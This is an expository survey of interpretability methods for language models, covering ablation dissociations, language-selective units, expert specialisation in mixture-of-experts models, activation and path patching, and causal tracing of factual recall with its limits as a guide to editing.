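Suppose a model answers 90% of arithmetic problems and 90% of grammar questions correctly. Researchers ablate component A, restore it, and then ablate component B.

| Ablated component | Accuracy on arithmetic | Accuracy on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% (down 40 points) | 88% (down 2 points) |
| B | 87% (down 3 points) | 55% (down 35 points) |

The row for A shows a single dissociation, in which removing a component harms performance on one task but has little effect on another. The two rows together show a double dissociation. Both terms come from neuropsychology, where researchers compare patients with different brain injuries.

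A single dissociation may only show that one task is more fragile. Suppose the right answer usually leads its nearest rival by 1 logit in arithmetic and by 4 in grammar. Damage that takes 2 logits off both leads will make the arithmetic answers wrong and leave the grammar answers right, even if the ablated component is not specific to arithmetic. Neuropsychologists raise the same objection about patients, because two tasks may draw on one shared resource, and the task that needs more of it fails first.

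A double dissociation largely answers the objection that arithmetic is simply more fragile than grammar. If it were, removing component B could not harm grammar and spare arithmetic. With only a single dissociation, researchers have to match the tasks for difficulty. Equal accuracy is a start, but a model can score 90% on both tasks and still favour the correct answers by much smaller margins on one of them. A better match is a pair of tasks on which performance falls equally when researchers ablate random components.

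Components can pass a looser statistical test without showing a double dissociation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) located neurons that seemed to matter most for Chinese or for English in 17 language models, ablated them, and measured the models' loss on 44 sentences in each language. Ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. The sum of the two differences, called the interaction, was still significantly positive in all 17. For example, if ablating the Chinese neurons raises loss on Chinese by 2.0 more than on English, and ablating the English neurons raises loss on English by 0.1 less than on Chinese, the interaction is 1.9. Which language showed a dissociation, and how clear it was, also depended on how the study measured a neuron's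 importance.

### A microprocessor and a reading network

Dissociations can mislead even when the measurements are perfect. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles. The chip's workings are known because engineers designed it. In a simulation of all 3,510 transistors, they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* still worked. Removing certain transistors stopped one game but not the other two.

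By the usual reasoning, transistors that only one of the three games depends on would be *Donkey Kong* transistors or *Space Invaders* transistors. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion badly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game. One game happens to need an operation that the other two can do without, and a fourth game might well need it too. The finding of specificity is correct for the three games tested, but it is little evidence of what the transistor does, and it may not hold if more games are tested.

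The psychologist David Plaut made a related point in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), using a small neural network that read words by way of their meanings. Damage to some parts of the network impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and damage elsewhere did the reverse. This is a double dissociation, but the network had learned to read all the words together and had no module for either kind. Concrete words had more features of meaning in this network, and they relied more on connections that refined a rough first estimate of the meaning. Abstract words relied more on the connections that produced the estimate, though the network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word.

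Plaut also compared individual cases that had equal amounts of damage and differed only in which connections it happened to hit. The effects varied so much that he warned against drawing conclusions from single patients, and the same caution applies to drawing conclusions from a single ablated attention head.

A dissociation supports the claim that a component matters more for one task than for another, but it does not show that the component is dedicated to the first task.

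### Language-selective units

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences and when they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, did the same with language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 made-up words. They treated each number in the residual stream after each layer as a unit, which gives 131,072 units for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They called the 1% of units with the largest difference between the two conditions the model's language units.

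On new inputs, these units again responded more to sentences than to non-words. They also responded more to sentences than to equations or C++ code, so they were selective. To test whether the units were necessary, AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated them in ten models and compared the damage with that from ablating three random sets of the same size. Ablating as little as 0.125% of all units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks (a standardised effect of 0.8), while ablating the random sets had little effect (0.1). With 1% of units ablated, a Mistral model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but after random ablation it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog".

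The same method gave mixed results for reasoning and for understanding other people's beliefs. The reasoning units mattered more than random units, in the expected way, in three of ten models, and the social units did so in four.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) object in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that the language units may just be outliers. Some units in these models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activation will tend to pick these units, and a model is so sensitive to them that rounding their values can ruin its performance. Random sets of units are a poor control because they will contain few outliers. A fairer control would be units whose activations are equally large but do not differ between sentences and non-words.

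AlKhamissi and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not find specificity to language. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic, but a model without its language units cannot process the question, so it fails every task posed in words.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested specificity in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each task, they estimated how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the difference between the two answers, and selected the top 0.1%. They then replaced those neurons' activations with those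 from the other prompt in the pair while the model worked on each of the other tasks.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Fall in accuracy, other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy, tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is good evidence of specificity. The intact models' average accuracy was similar in all four domains, between 81% and 85%, and accuracy in each domain fell most when its own neurons were ablated, so differences in difficulty can't explain the pattern. The results were also similar when Han and colleagues used mean or zero ablation. GPT-2 also represents the meanings of physical and social words, but it cannot do the reasoning tasks and showed only a broad division between language and everything else. The division among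 kinds of reasoning is therefore unlikely to reflect vocabulary alone.

Han and colleagues could remove language neurons without harming reasoning, but AlKhamissi and colleagues could not, probably because they selected different kinds of components. Han and colleagues compared pairs such as "Some customers know these" and "Some customers know this", which picks out neurons that help the model choose between "men" and "man". AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, which picks out units that respond to readable text in general. A model needs those units for any task given in words.

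The domains also don't correspond to fixed blocks of neurons. The top neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Hanna and colleagues had found even less sign of a language block when they compared circuits for ten tasks in five smaller models. Two circuits for grammar and word-form tasks typically shared 15% of their connections, hardly more than the 11% shared between one of these circuits and a circuit for reasoning or factual recall. But circuits for language tasks performed other language tasks better than non-language tasks, so tasks can be related in function even when their circuits share few parts.

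### What an expert-usage chart counts

Mixture-of-experts models look like the most obvious place to find specialists, because they come already divided into parts. At each layer, the router multiplies a token's vector $h$ by a matrix $P$ to get a score for every expert. It selects the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores and mixes their outputs:

$$g = Ph, \qquad y = \sum_{e \in S} s_e\,E_e(h)$$

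Here $E_e(h)$ is the output of expert $e$, and $s_e$ is its routing weight, usually a softmax of the scores. In this notation, the share that an expert-usage chart shows for expert $e$ is

$$u_e = \frac{\text{number of tokens for which } e \in S}{k \times \text{number of tokens}}$$

If a router picks two of eight experts for each of 1,000 tokens, it makes 2,000 choices. An expert that accounts for 500 of them has a share of 25%, twice the even share of one-eighth. A chart of these shares counts each choice equally, whether the expert's routing weight is 0.9 or 0.1. It also omits the size of the expert's output and whether another expert could have produced the same output. So it shows at most how selectively the router chooses experts.

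In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether usage statistics predict how much a model relies on an expert. They took four statistics that engineers use to decide which experts to delete, including how often the router picks an expert and its average routing weight. At 200 token positions in each of five layers in each of three models, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared the harm to the model's next prediction. Removing the higher-ranked expert did not reliably cause more harm in any of the 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic.

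Engmann and colleagues also ranked experts by their routing weight on the token in question. This predicted the harm in the last layer of one model, OLMoE, which they take as proof that the experiment was sensitive enough. But the contrast between routing weight and the usage statistics is smaller than it sounds, because the OLMoE effect had a standardised size of 0.231 and one of the usage statistics came close to that in the last layer of another model. They discounted the usage statistic's result because a second statistical test did not meet their strict threshold.

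Redundancy explains much of the null result. In the layers tested among OLMoE's first ten, removing seven of a token's eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average. The loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the right token. When removing almost all of the active experts has so little effect, no statistic can predict well which one matters. In the last layer, by contrast, removing two raised the loss by 0.155.

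### The case against specialised experts

Three studies from 2026 argue against the idea that each expert has its own subject.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, gave three models multiple-choice questions from 57 school and professional subjects, which they grouped into nine domains. For each domain, they averaged the routing weights in each layer and listed the experts with the highest averages, taking as many as the model uses per token. They compared the lists for each pair of domains by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on either. The average overlap was about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight experts that share seven have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs of domains had seven or eight of their top eight experts in common. A group of two to five experts, which they call a "standing committee", received up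 to 70.5% of the total routing weight in a layer.

The method is biased towards finding generalists. An expert with 10% of the routing weight in every domain will outrank one with 3% in law and none elsewhere, although the second is the better candidate for a specialist. Wang, Xu and colleagues also recorded the routing at the last token of each prompt by default. Exam questions in a fixed format tend to end the same way whatever the subject, which may explain part of the overlap.

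Wang, Xu and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite needs its committees of experts. The intact model answered 39% of the questions correctly. Masking the committee in a single layer lowered this to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer, and raised the share of questions the model left unanswered from 3% to more than a third. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare this with masking random experts or others used equally often, so the experiment shows that the committee matters, but not that it matters more than its frequent use would suggest.

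Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain where routing patterns come from. Because the router only multiplies by a matrix, tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores:

$$\lVert Ph_i - Ph_j \rVert \le \lVert P \rVert\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert$$

If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are close, the right-hand side is small, so the two tokens will mostly go to the same experts. Tokens with distant vectors can also go to the same experts if the vectors differ mainly in directions that $P$ ignores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version that uses only the directions in which the vectors vary most, and confirm the pattern in five models. Texts about different subjects tend to go to different experts because the earlier layers have given them different vectors. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, the word "apple" goes to largely the same experts in the first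 layer whether it appears in everyday text or in code, but to increasingly different ones in later layers.

Those vectors contain much more than the subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran three mixture-of-experts models on solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. Two solutions to the same problem by different language models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than two solutions to different problems by the same language model. The routing depended about as much on which language model wrote the solution as on which problem it solved.

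Routing can also change between the prompt and the answer. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a hard exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon went to nearly the same experts, but the patterns diverged once the model began its answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then kept only the 12 busiest of 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen using a single paragraph of text. The model's loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but its loss on answers rose substantially. A usage chart based on prompts alone would have missed experts that the model needs for its answers. The researchers did not find such similar prompt routing in every model, and suspect that it comes from the fixed opening of gpt-oss's answers.

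*RouterInterp* makes the most direct case against the view that each expert specialises in a single subject. For each expert, it took the 20 learned features that best predict when the router will pick that expert, and sorted them into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had one subject, all 20 features should fall into one group, while 20 features drawn at random would fall into about 16.6 groups. The average was about eleven, which is closer to the random figure. The count depends on how finely meanings are divided, and a medical specialist's features might be split into anatomy, drugs and surgery. But one expert responds to both C preprocessor commands and herbs and spices, which would not belong together even if the groups were broader.

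Combining unrelated topics in one expert may even be useful. C commands and spices rarely appear in the same text, so one expert can handle both with little risk of confusing them. *RouterInterp* also suggests that training contributes to the mixing. Developers usually penalise a router for sending too many tokens to the same expert. If a training batch contains few subjects, the router can avoid the penalty only by spreading each subject over many experts.

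### Removing and steering experts

The evidence for specialised experts comes mostly from interventions. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) built a small model with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert reads one direction in activation space and writes another, so it is more like a neuron than an expert in Mixtral. They labelled experts by the words their output promotes, and judged about 15% to have a single clear meaning and 65% to be moderately mixed.

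Blocking an expert labelled for time lowered the probability of time words by about a third on prompts that called for them, and blocking one labelled for places lowered the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking an expert for numbers or one for connectives such as "Moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts. Blocking random experts also had no effect, but this is a weak control because the router uses only four of 1,024 experts at a time, so a random expert is almost certainly inactive already. A better control would be to block another expert that is active on the same prompt.

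The stronger evidence comes from rewriting the place expert's output vector, which nearly halved the probability of place words where they were expected and changed nothing on control prompts. Ternovtsii and Bilak also pushed the router towards the time expert, which raised the probability of time words from 0.17 to 0.49. That push changes the scores of every expert in the layer, so the time expert may not be responsible for the whole increase.

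In ordinary models, *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looked for experts that store particular facts, using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Switching off the experts selected for a question made the model lose the right answer more often than switching off random ones, a difference of more than 40% in one model and about 30% in another. Switching off experts selected for a different question did only 2% to 3% more damage than switching off random ones, so the selected experts were not just ones that the model needs for every question.

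Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, ran a stricter test on broad domains in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. They chose six families of 16 experts that the router favours for particular kinds of text, and fixed their hypotheses before removing any experts. A family passed if removing it harmed the model's performance on its own kind of text more than removing 16 random experts would, and if the harm on any other kind was at most a third as large. They applied the rule to the raw numbers, then again allowing for statistical uncertainty. The harms in the table are increases in loss.

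| Family | Harm to its own text | Upper range for random experts | Largest harm to other text | Passes on raw numbers | Passes with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Yes, barely | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | No | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Yes | No |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | No, barely | No |
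| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | No | No |

Every family except general reasoning passed the test of need, but only the Arabic experts clearly passed the test of specificity. Some results also depended on the measure. Removing the mathematics experts looked fairly specific when Salomone and colleagues measured the probability of correct solutions, but when the model had to solve problems, the removal harmed general reasoning nearly as much as mathematics. Removing the code experts greatly raised the loss on code but did not change the share of programming problems the model solved. These problem sets were small (25 mathematics and 60 programming problems), so the tests could easily miss a moderate effect.

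The test may reject some families that are in fact specialised. The Spanish experts failed because removing them raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43, but removing 16 random experts can raise it by up to 0.64. Arabic seems to be fragile in this model, so the damage may have nothing to do with Spanish. Also, as Salomone and colleagues describe the method, a family is a single list of 16 expert numbers, and they switched off the experts with those numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 30 in the next, so a family could easily mix real specialists with experts that only share their numbers.

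Individual neurons within experts may be more clearly specialised than the experts themselves. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked neurons by their importance for a domain, regardless of which expert they belonged to. Zeroing the top 10% for code reduced scores on two programming benchmarks to 0.4% or less in all six models tested. Removing the same number of low-ranked neurons lowered scores by at most five points. This shows that the models need the top-ranked neurons for programming, although low-ranked neurons are the least demanding comparison available. Showing that the top-ranked neurons are specific to programming requires comparing how much their removal harms programming with how much it harms other tasks.

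### Facts, definitions and units

Most of these findings are compatible. In the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Wang, Xu and colleagues found an overlap of 0.87 between the top experts for different academic subjects, while Salomone and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.19 between the sets of experts for languages and the sets for tasks. The academic questions were all in English and in the same format, so it is not surprising that the model used many of the same experts for them.

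Much of the dispute is about what "specialised" means. Sceptics would call an expert specialised only if it handled one broad subject and little else. *RouterInterp* accepts that removing certain experts can damage performance in a language or on a task, but argues that this shows only that those experts take part in it. An expert that is often active on Spanish may still be active mostly on other text. The intervention studies claim that an expert matters more for one thing than for another. Both claims can be true of the same expert, since it can meet all three conditions for Spanish relative to Arabic and still process text about herbs and spices.

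The two sides also study different units. A subject such as law may be too broad for one expert, which may instead specialise in a narrower task. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes experts as specialists in fine-grained operations. One expert in OLMoE, for example, completes the jargon of role-playing games, expanding "DR" to "Damage Reduction". A usage chart with a bar for "games" or "literature" would probably not reveal this specialisation. The results of Han and colleagues also suggest that the choice of unit matters, since they found clear specificity in scattered groups of neurons in models without experts.

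Two masking results appear to conflict. Masking a few committee experts in a single layer severely impaired DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but when Salomone and colleagues masked up to 32 of the most widely shared experts in Command A+, its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell by only about 0.11. The models differ greatly in size, which may explain the difference. Many of DeepSeek's failures were also missing answers, so it may have lost the answer format rather than the knowledge. It would help to mask committee experts and equally active experts outside the committee in the same model, and compare how much each changes the probability of the right answer.

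## Tests of whether information takes a particular route

An ablation can show that a model needs a component for a task, but not where the component gets its information or where its output goes. For example, a language model should continue the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Someone might claim that the landmark's identity builds up at the last token of its name, that feed-forward layers there retrieve the city, and that attention heads then copy the city to the end of the prompt. This is a route claim, meaning that changing the landmark changes the predicted city through particular positions and components. To test it, researchers have to change the information carried along that path and leave the other paths alone.

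### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose $x$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is a corrupted version in which the landmark is unrecognisable, and $M$ is an activation somewhere in between, which statisticians call the mediator. Let $Y(x, m)$ be the model's score for "Seattle" when it processes prompt $x$ while a researcher holds the mediator at the value $m$. The total effect of the landmark's name is

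$$\text{TE} = Y(x, M(x)) - Y(\tilde{x}, M(\tilde{x}))$$

The indirect effect is the part that the mediator can carry by itself. The prompt stays corrupted, and only the mediator takes its clean value:

$$\text{IE} = Y(\tilde{x}, M(x)) - Y(\tilde{x}, M(\tilde{x}))$$

The direct effect is what gets through by every other route, with the mediator held at its corrupted value:

$$\text{DE} = Y(x, M(\tilde{x})) - Y(\tilde{x}, M(\tilde{x}))$$

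If the mediator adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle" and the other routes add 1, the indirect effect is 3, the direct effect is 1 and the total effect is 4. An effect is always "direct" relative to a chosen mediator. In their study of self-repair, McGrath and colleagues used the word more narrowly, to mean what a layer's output adds to a logit without passing through any other component.

### Activation patching on one prompt

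Activation patching measures these effects by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give the probabilities for the Space Needle prompt. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an older language model with 6 billion parameters. The procedure has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher stores the activations.
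2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the patched run, the researcher adds the noise again but overwrites one activation with its stored clean value. The rest of the model responds as it normally would.

Suppose the probability in the patched run is 0.462 (an invented figure). The share of the effect restored is then

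$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0.462 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} = 0.5$$

The numerator is the indirect effect, and the denominator is the total effect. Researchers repeat the third run for every position and layer and plot the results as a heat map.

If a patch replaces the residual stream at layer 15, the clean value contains everything that the first 15 layers wrote there. A share of 0.5 therefore shows that information about the landmark has reached that place in a form that later layers can use. It does not show which layer put the information there, or that the patched layer computed half of the answer.

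The result also depends on how the two prompts differ. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that deal with the language of the prompt. A component that treats both prompts alike, such as one that signals that the answer should be a place, does not show up. Random noise is a cruder contrast. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly weaker noise than researchers had used before, a model may still give the right answer, which leaves nothing for patching to restore.

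The choice of scale can also distort the heat map. Adding 2 to a logit raises a probability of 0.001 to about 0.007, but a probability of 0.27 to about 0.73. Two components that make the same contribution to the logit can therefore have very different shades on a map of probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, because each component can add a fixed amount to it. However, the corrupted model often favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can narrow the gap and look like a partial recovery.

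### Restoring clean activations and inserting corrupted ones

Researchers can also patch the other way, copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the model then gets the answer wrong. Restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the model needs the clean value for that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not equivalent and use logic gates to illustrate the difference.

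Suppose components A and B both feed a third component that determines the output. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. If the third component is an AND gate, it gives the right answer only when both inputs are 1, whereas an OR gate gives the right answer when at least one input is 1.

| Gate | Restore A in the corrupted run | Insert corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
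| AND | 1 and 0: still wrong | 0 and 1: now wrong |
| OR | 1 or 0: now right | 0 or 1: still right |

Restoring components one at a time finds both inputs of an OR gate but neither input of an AND gate. Inserting corrupted values one at a time does the reverse. A researcher who used only one of these methods could miss half of the components on a route, and the heat map would not show that any were missing.

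The gates also show why effects along different routes may not add up to the total. If A is the mediator and B is the other route, the total effect is 1 for both gates. The indirect and direct effects are both 0 for the AND gate and both 1 for the OR gate. So if one component accounts for 50% of an effect, the other components don't necessarily account for the remaining 50%.

An attention head and its backup roughly form an OR gate, like the two riflemen in Pearl's firing squad. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that most methods for finding circuits insert corrupted activations, so they tend to miss such backups. They propose patching in both directions. A connection that matters only when corrupted belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only when restored belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters both ways adds its contribution.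 In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths with different functions that the model needed together. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also patches in both directions.

The sorting depends on the cut-off researchers set for counting an effect. A connection with a modest additive effect might pass the cut-off in one direction and narrowly miss it in the other, which would make it look like part of a gate. Chen and colleagues recognise this problem and measure how well the two cut-offs match.

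### Path patching and blocked attention

Patching a component changes everything downstream of it, so it cannot distinguish between two routes that start at that component. Suppose component A adds 3 to a logit in each of two models. In the first, A affects only component B, which passes the whole effect on to the output. In the second, A adds 2 to the output directly, and B takes A's output as input and adds 1 more. Corrupting A lowers the logit by 3 in both models, and corrupting B has some effect in both.

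Path patching distinguishes the two cases by letting the patch reach only one target. The researcher gives the output the corrupted version of A but gives B the clean version. The logit then stays the same in the first model and falls by 2 in the second. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as distinguishing mediation, where A works through B, from amplification, where B adjusts an effect that A already has.

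They also give an invented example, with the whole route specified, in which a model continues "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head and one neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. Replacing activations with those from random words shows that the model needs the vectors for both words, the head and the neuron. Restoring clean activations one at a time identifies only the neuron's output. The head and the vector for "Peace" form an AND gate, so restoring just one of them has no effect.

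With path patching, a researcher can restore the answer by making two connections clean, the one from "Nobel" to the head and the one from "Peace" to the neuron. The connection from the head to the neuron then becomes clean by itself. If the researcher instead corrupts every connection except a chosen few, all three have to stay clean for the model to keep giving the answer. Restoration therefore needs only a cross-section of the route, while corruption tests the whole route. Neither experiment shows what each connection carries. To find that out, researchers need corrupted prompts that change only one of the two words.

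A related method blocks attention between chosen positions. The researcher sets a head's score for one position to minus infinity before the softmax, so that position's attention weight becomes zero. To test whether information about the city passes directly from the landmark's name to the end of the Space Needle prompt, the researcher would stop the last position from attending to the name in a range of layers and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" falls.

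When attention to one word is blocked, the softmax redistributes it to the others. If a head gives 0.5 of its attention to a sink, 0.3 to the landmark and 0.2 to another word, blocking the landmark raises the other two weights to about 0.71 and 0.29. The head now draws over 40% more from the remaining word, so some of the damage may come from this increase rather than from losing the landmark. If blocking has no effect, the information may still have travelled indirectly, from the landmark to "city" in one layer and from "city" to the last position in a later one. Ruling out this indirect route requires blocking those connections too.

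### Where a language model recalls a fact

Factual recall is the best-known case of tracing a route with these methods. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran the three-step procedure, which they called causal tracing, on 1,000 facts with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.

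The averaged heat map had two dark areas, one at the last token of the prompt in the final layers and one at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the state there at layer 15 brought back 8.7 of the 18.6 points. Meng and colleagues then restored the feed-forward and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the feed-forward effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

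Part of this pattern follows from the procedure. Before the first layer, the runs differ only at the subject's tokens, so only a patch there can help. After the last layer, the next word depends only on the final position, so a patch can help only at that position. In any model that answers correctly, the effect therefore has to move from the subject's tokens to the final position. The heat map also shows that the effect gathers at the *last* subject token and stays there until the middle layers, which the procedure does not guarantee.

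Meng and colleagues tested the role of the feed-forward layers with a form of path patching. They restored the clean state at the last subject token but froze that token's feed-forward layers at their corrupted outputs. Restoring an early layer's state then had little effect, so its information must normally pass through those feed-forward layers. Restoring a later layer's state worked almost as well as it did without the freezing. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such change. This is much better evidence for a route than the heat map, since it shows what happens when one path is blocked.

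From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. In 2023, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva and colleagues, supported the copying step with experiments that blocked attention. They found that the prompt's last position first received information about the relation ("is in the city of") and only later information about the subject. By then, early feed-forward layers had added many of the subject's attributes at its last token. In their account, attention heads often picked out the requested attribute from among these instead of just copying information.

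*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) later repeated the experiment on GPT-J with 501 facts and found a similar overall structure. However, attention in the earliest layers also had a strong effect at the last subject token, perhaps because the model was combining several tokens into a name.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged prompts by replacing or misspelling words, then patched clean activations into much newer models, including Qwen3-32B, as they processed those prompts. Patching had the largest effect at the damaged positions in early layers, at undamaged positions in later layers, and finally at the last position. The tasks were reading comprehension and multiple choice, so the results support the general claim that information moves towards the end of a prompt, but not the claim that middle feed-forward layers store facts.

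### Why the traced location does not predict where an edit works

Meng and colleagues also tested their account by editing facts in the model. Their method, ROME, adds a small correction to the output matrix of one feed-forward layer, so that the vector for "Space Needle" produces a new output and the model answers, say, "Paris". In one test on GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer for 99.8% of the facts. If a fact is stored in the layer that tracing identifies, it seems reasonable to expect an edit to work best there.

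For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, Hase and colleagues compared the share of the effect restored by causal tracing with ROME's rewrite score, which is the gain in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible gain. They did this at several layers, using a tracing window of five neighbouring layers. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero at most layers. Many facts also had their strongest effects outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers normally made their edits, but this variation was not visible in the averaged heat map.

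A statistical model based only on which layer Hase and colleagues had edited explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. The small gain is a little less striking given that ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When almost every edit succeeds, nothing can predict success very well. But these high scores can't fully explain the small gain. When Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, the situation most like tracing itself.

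Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where information is present in a model's activations, but not where a change to the weights will best alter the output. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what others have contributed. On this view, tracing can still measure information flow. However, researchers had often cited a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right location, and an edit cannot confirm this if it works nearly everywhere.

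### The dispute over patched directions

An intervention can also change the output by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can easily happen when researchers patch a single direction in activation space instead of a whole component. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1, from a source vector $h'$ into a vector $h$, gives

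$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

The smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into the hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second hidden number plus the third. The output is therefore $2 \times 0 + x = x$, which comes entirely from the third hidden number. The first has no influence on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second could influence the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*.

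Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, so that $h' = (5, 0, 5)$ and $h = (1, 0, 1)$.

| Direction patched | Hidden vector afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second together, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two inputs differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along the chosen direction, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$. The difference comes entirely from the disconnected number, but the patch also writes to the dormant one, which then adds 4 to the output. This direction looks just as good as the true one when judged by its effect on the output.

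Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small's name-prediction task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that information to choose the other name. The researchers trained a direction to make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. The table shows how much patching reduced the right name's logit lead over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name came out ahead on average.

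| Place patched | Trained direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Everything at that place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside feed-forward layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on activity that cannot normally reach the output, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues call the feed-forward direction an interpretability illusion. The residual stream direction passed the same test, which this time treated activity as disconnected if the three main name-choosing heads could not read it.

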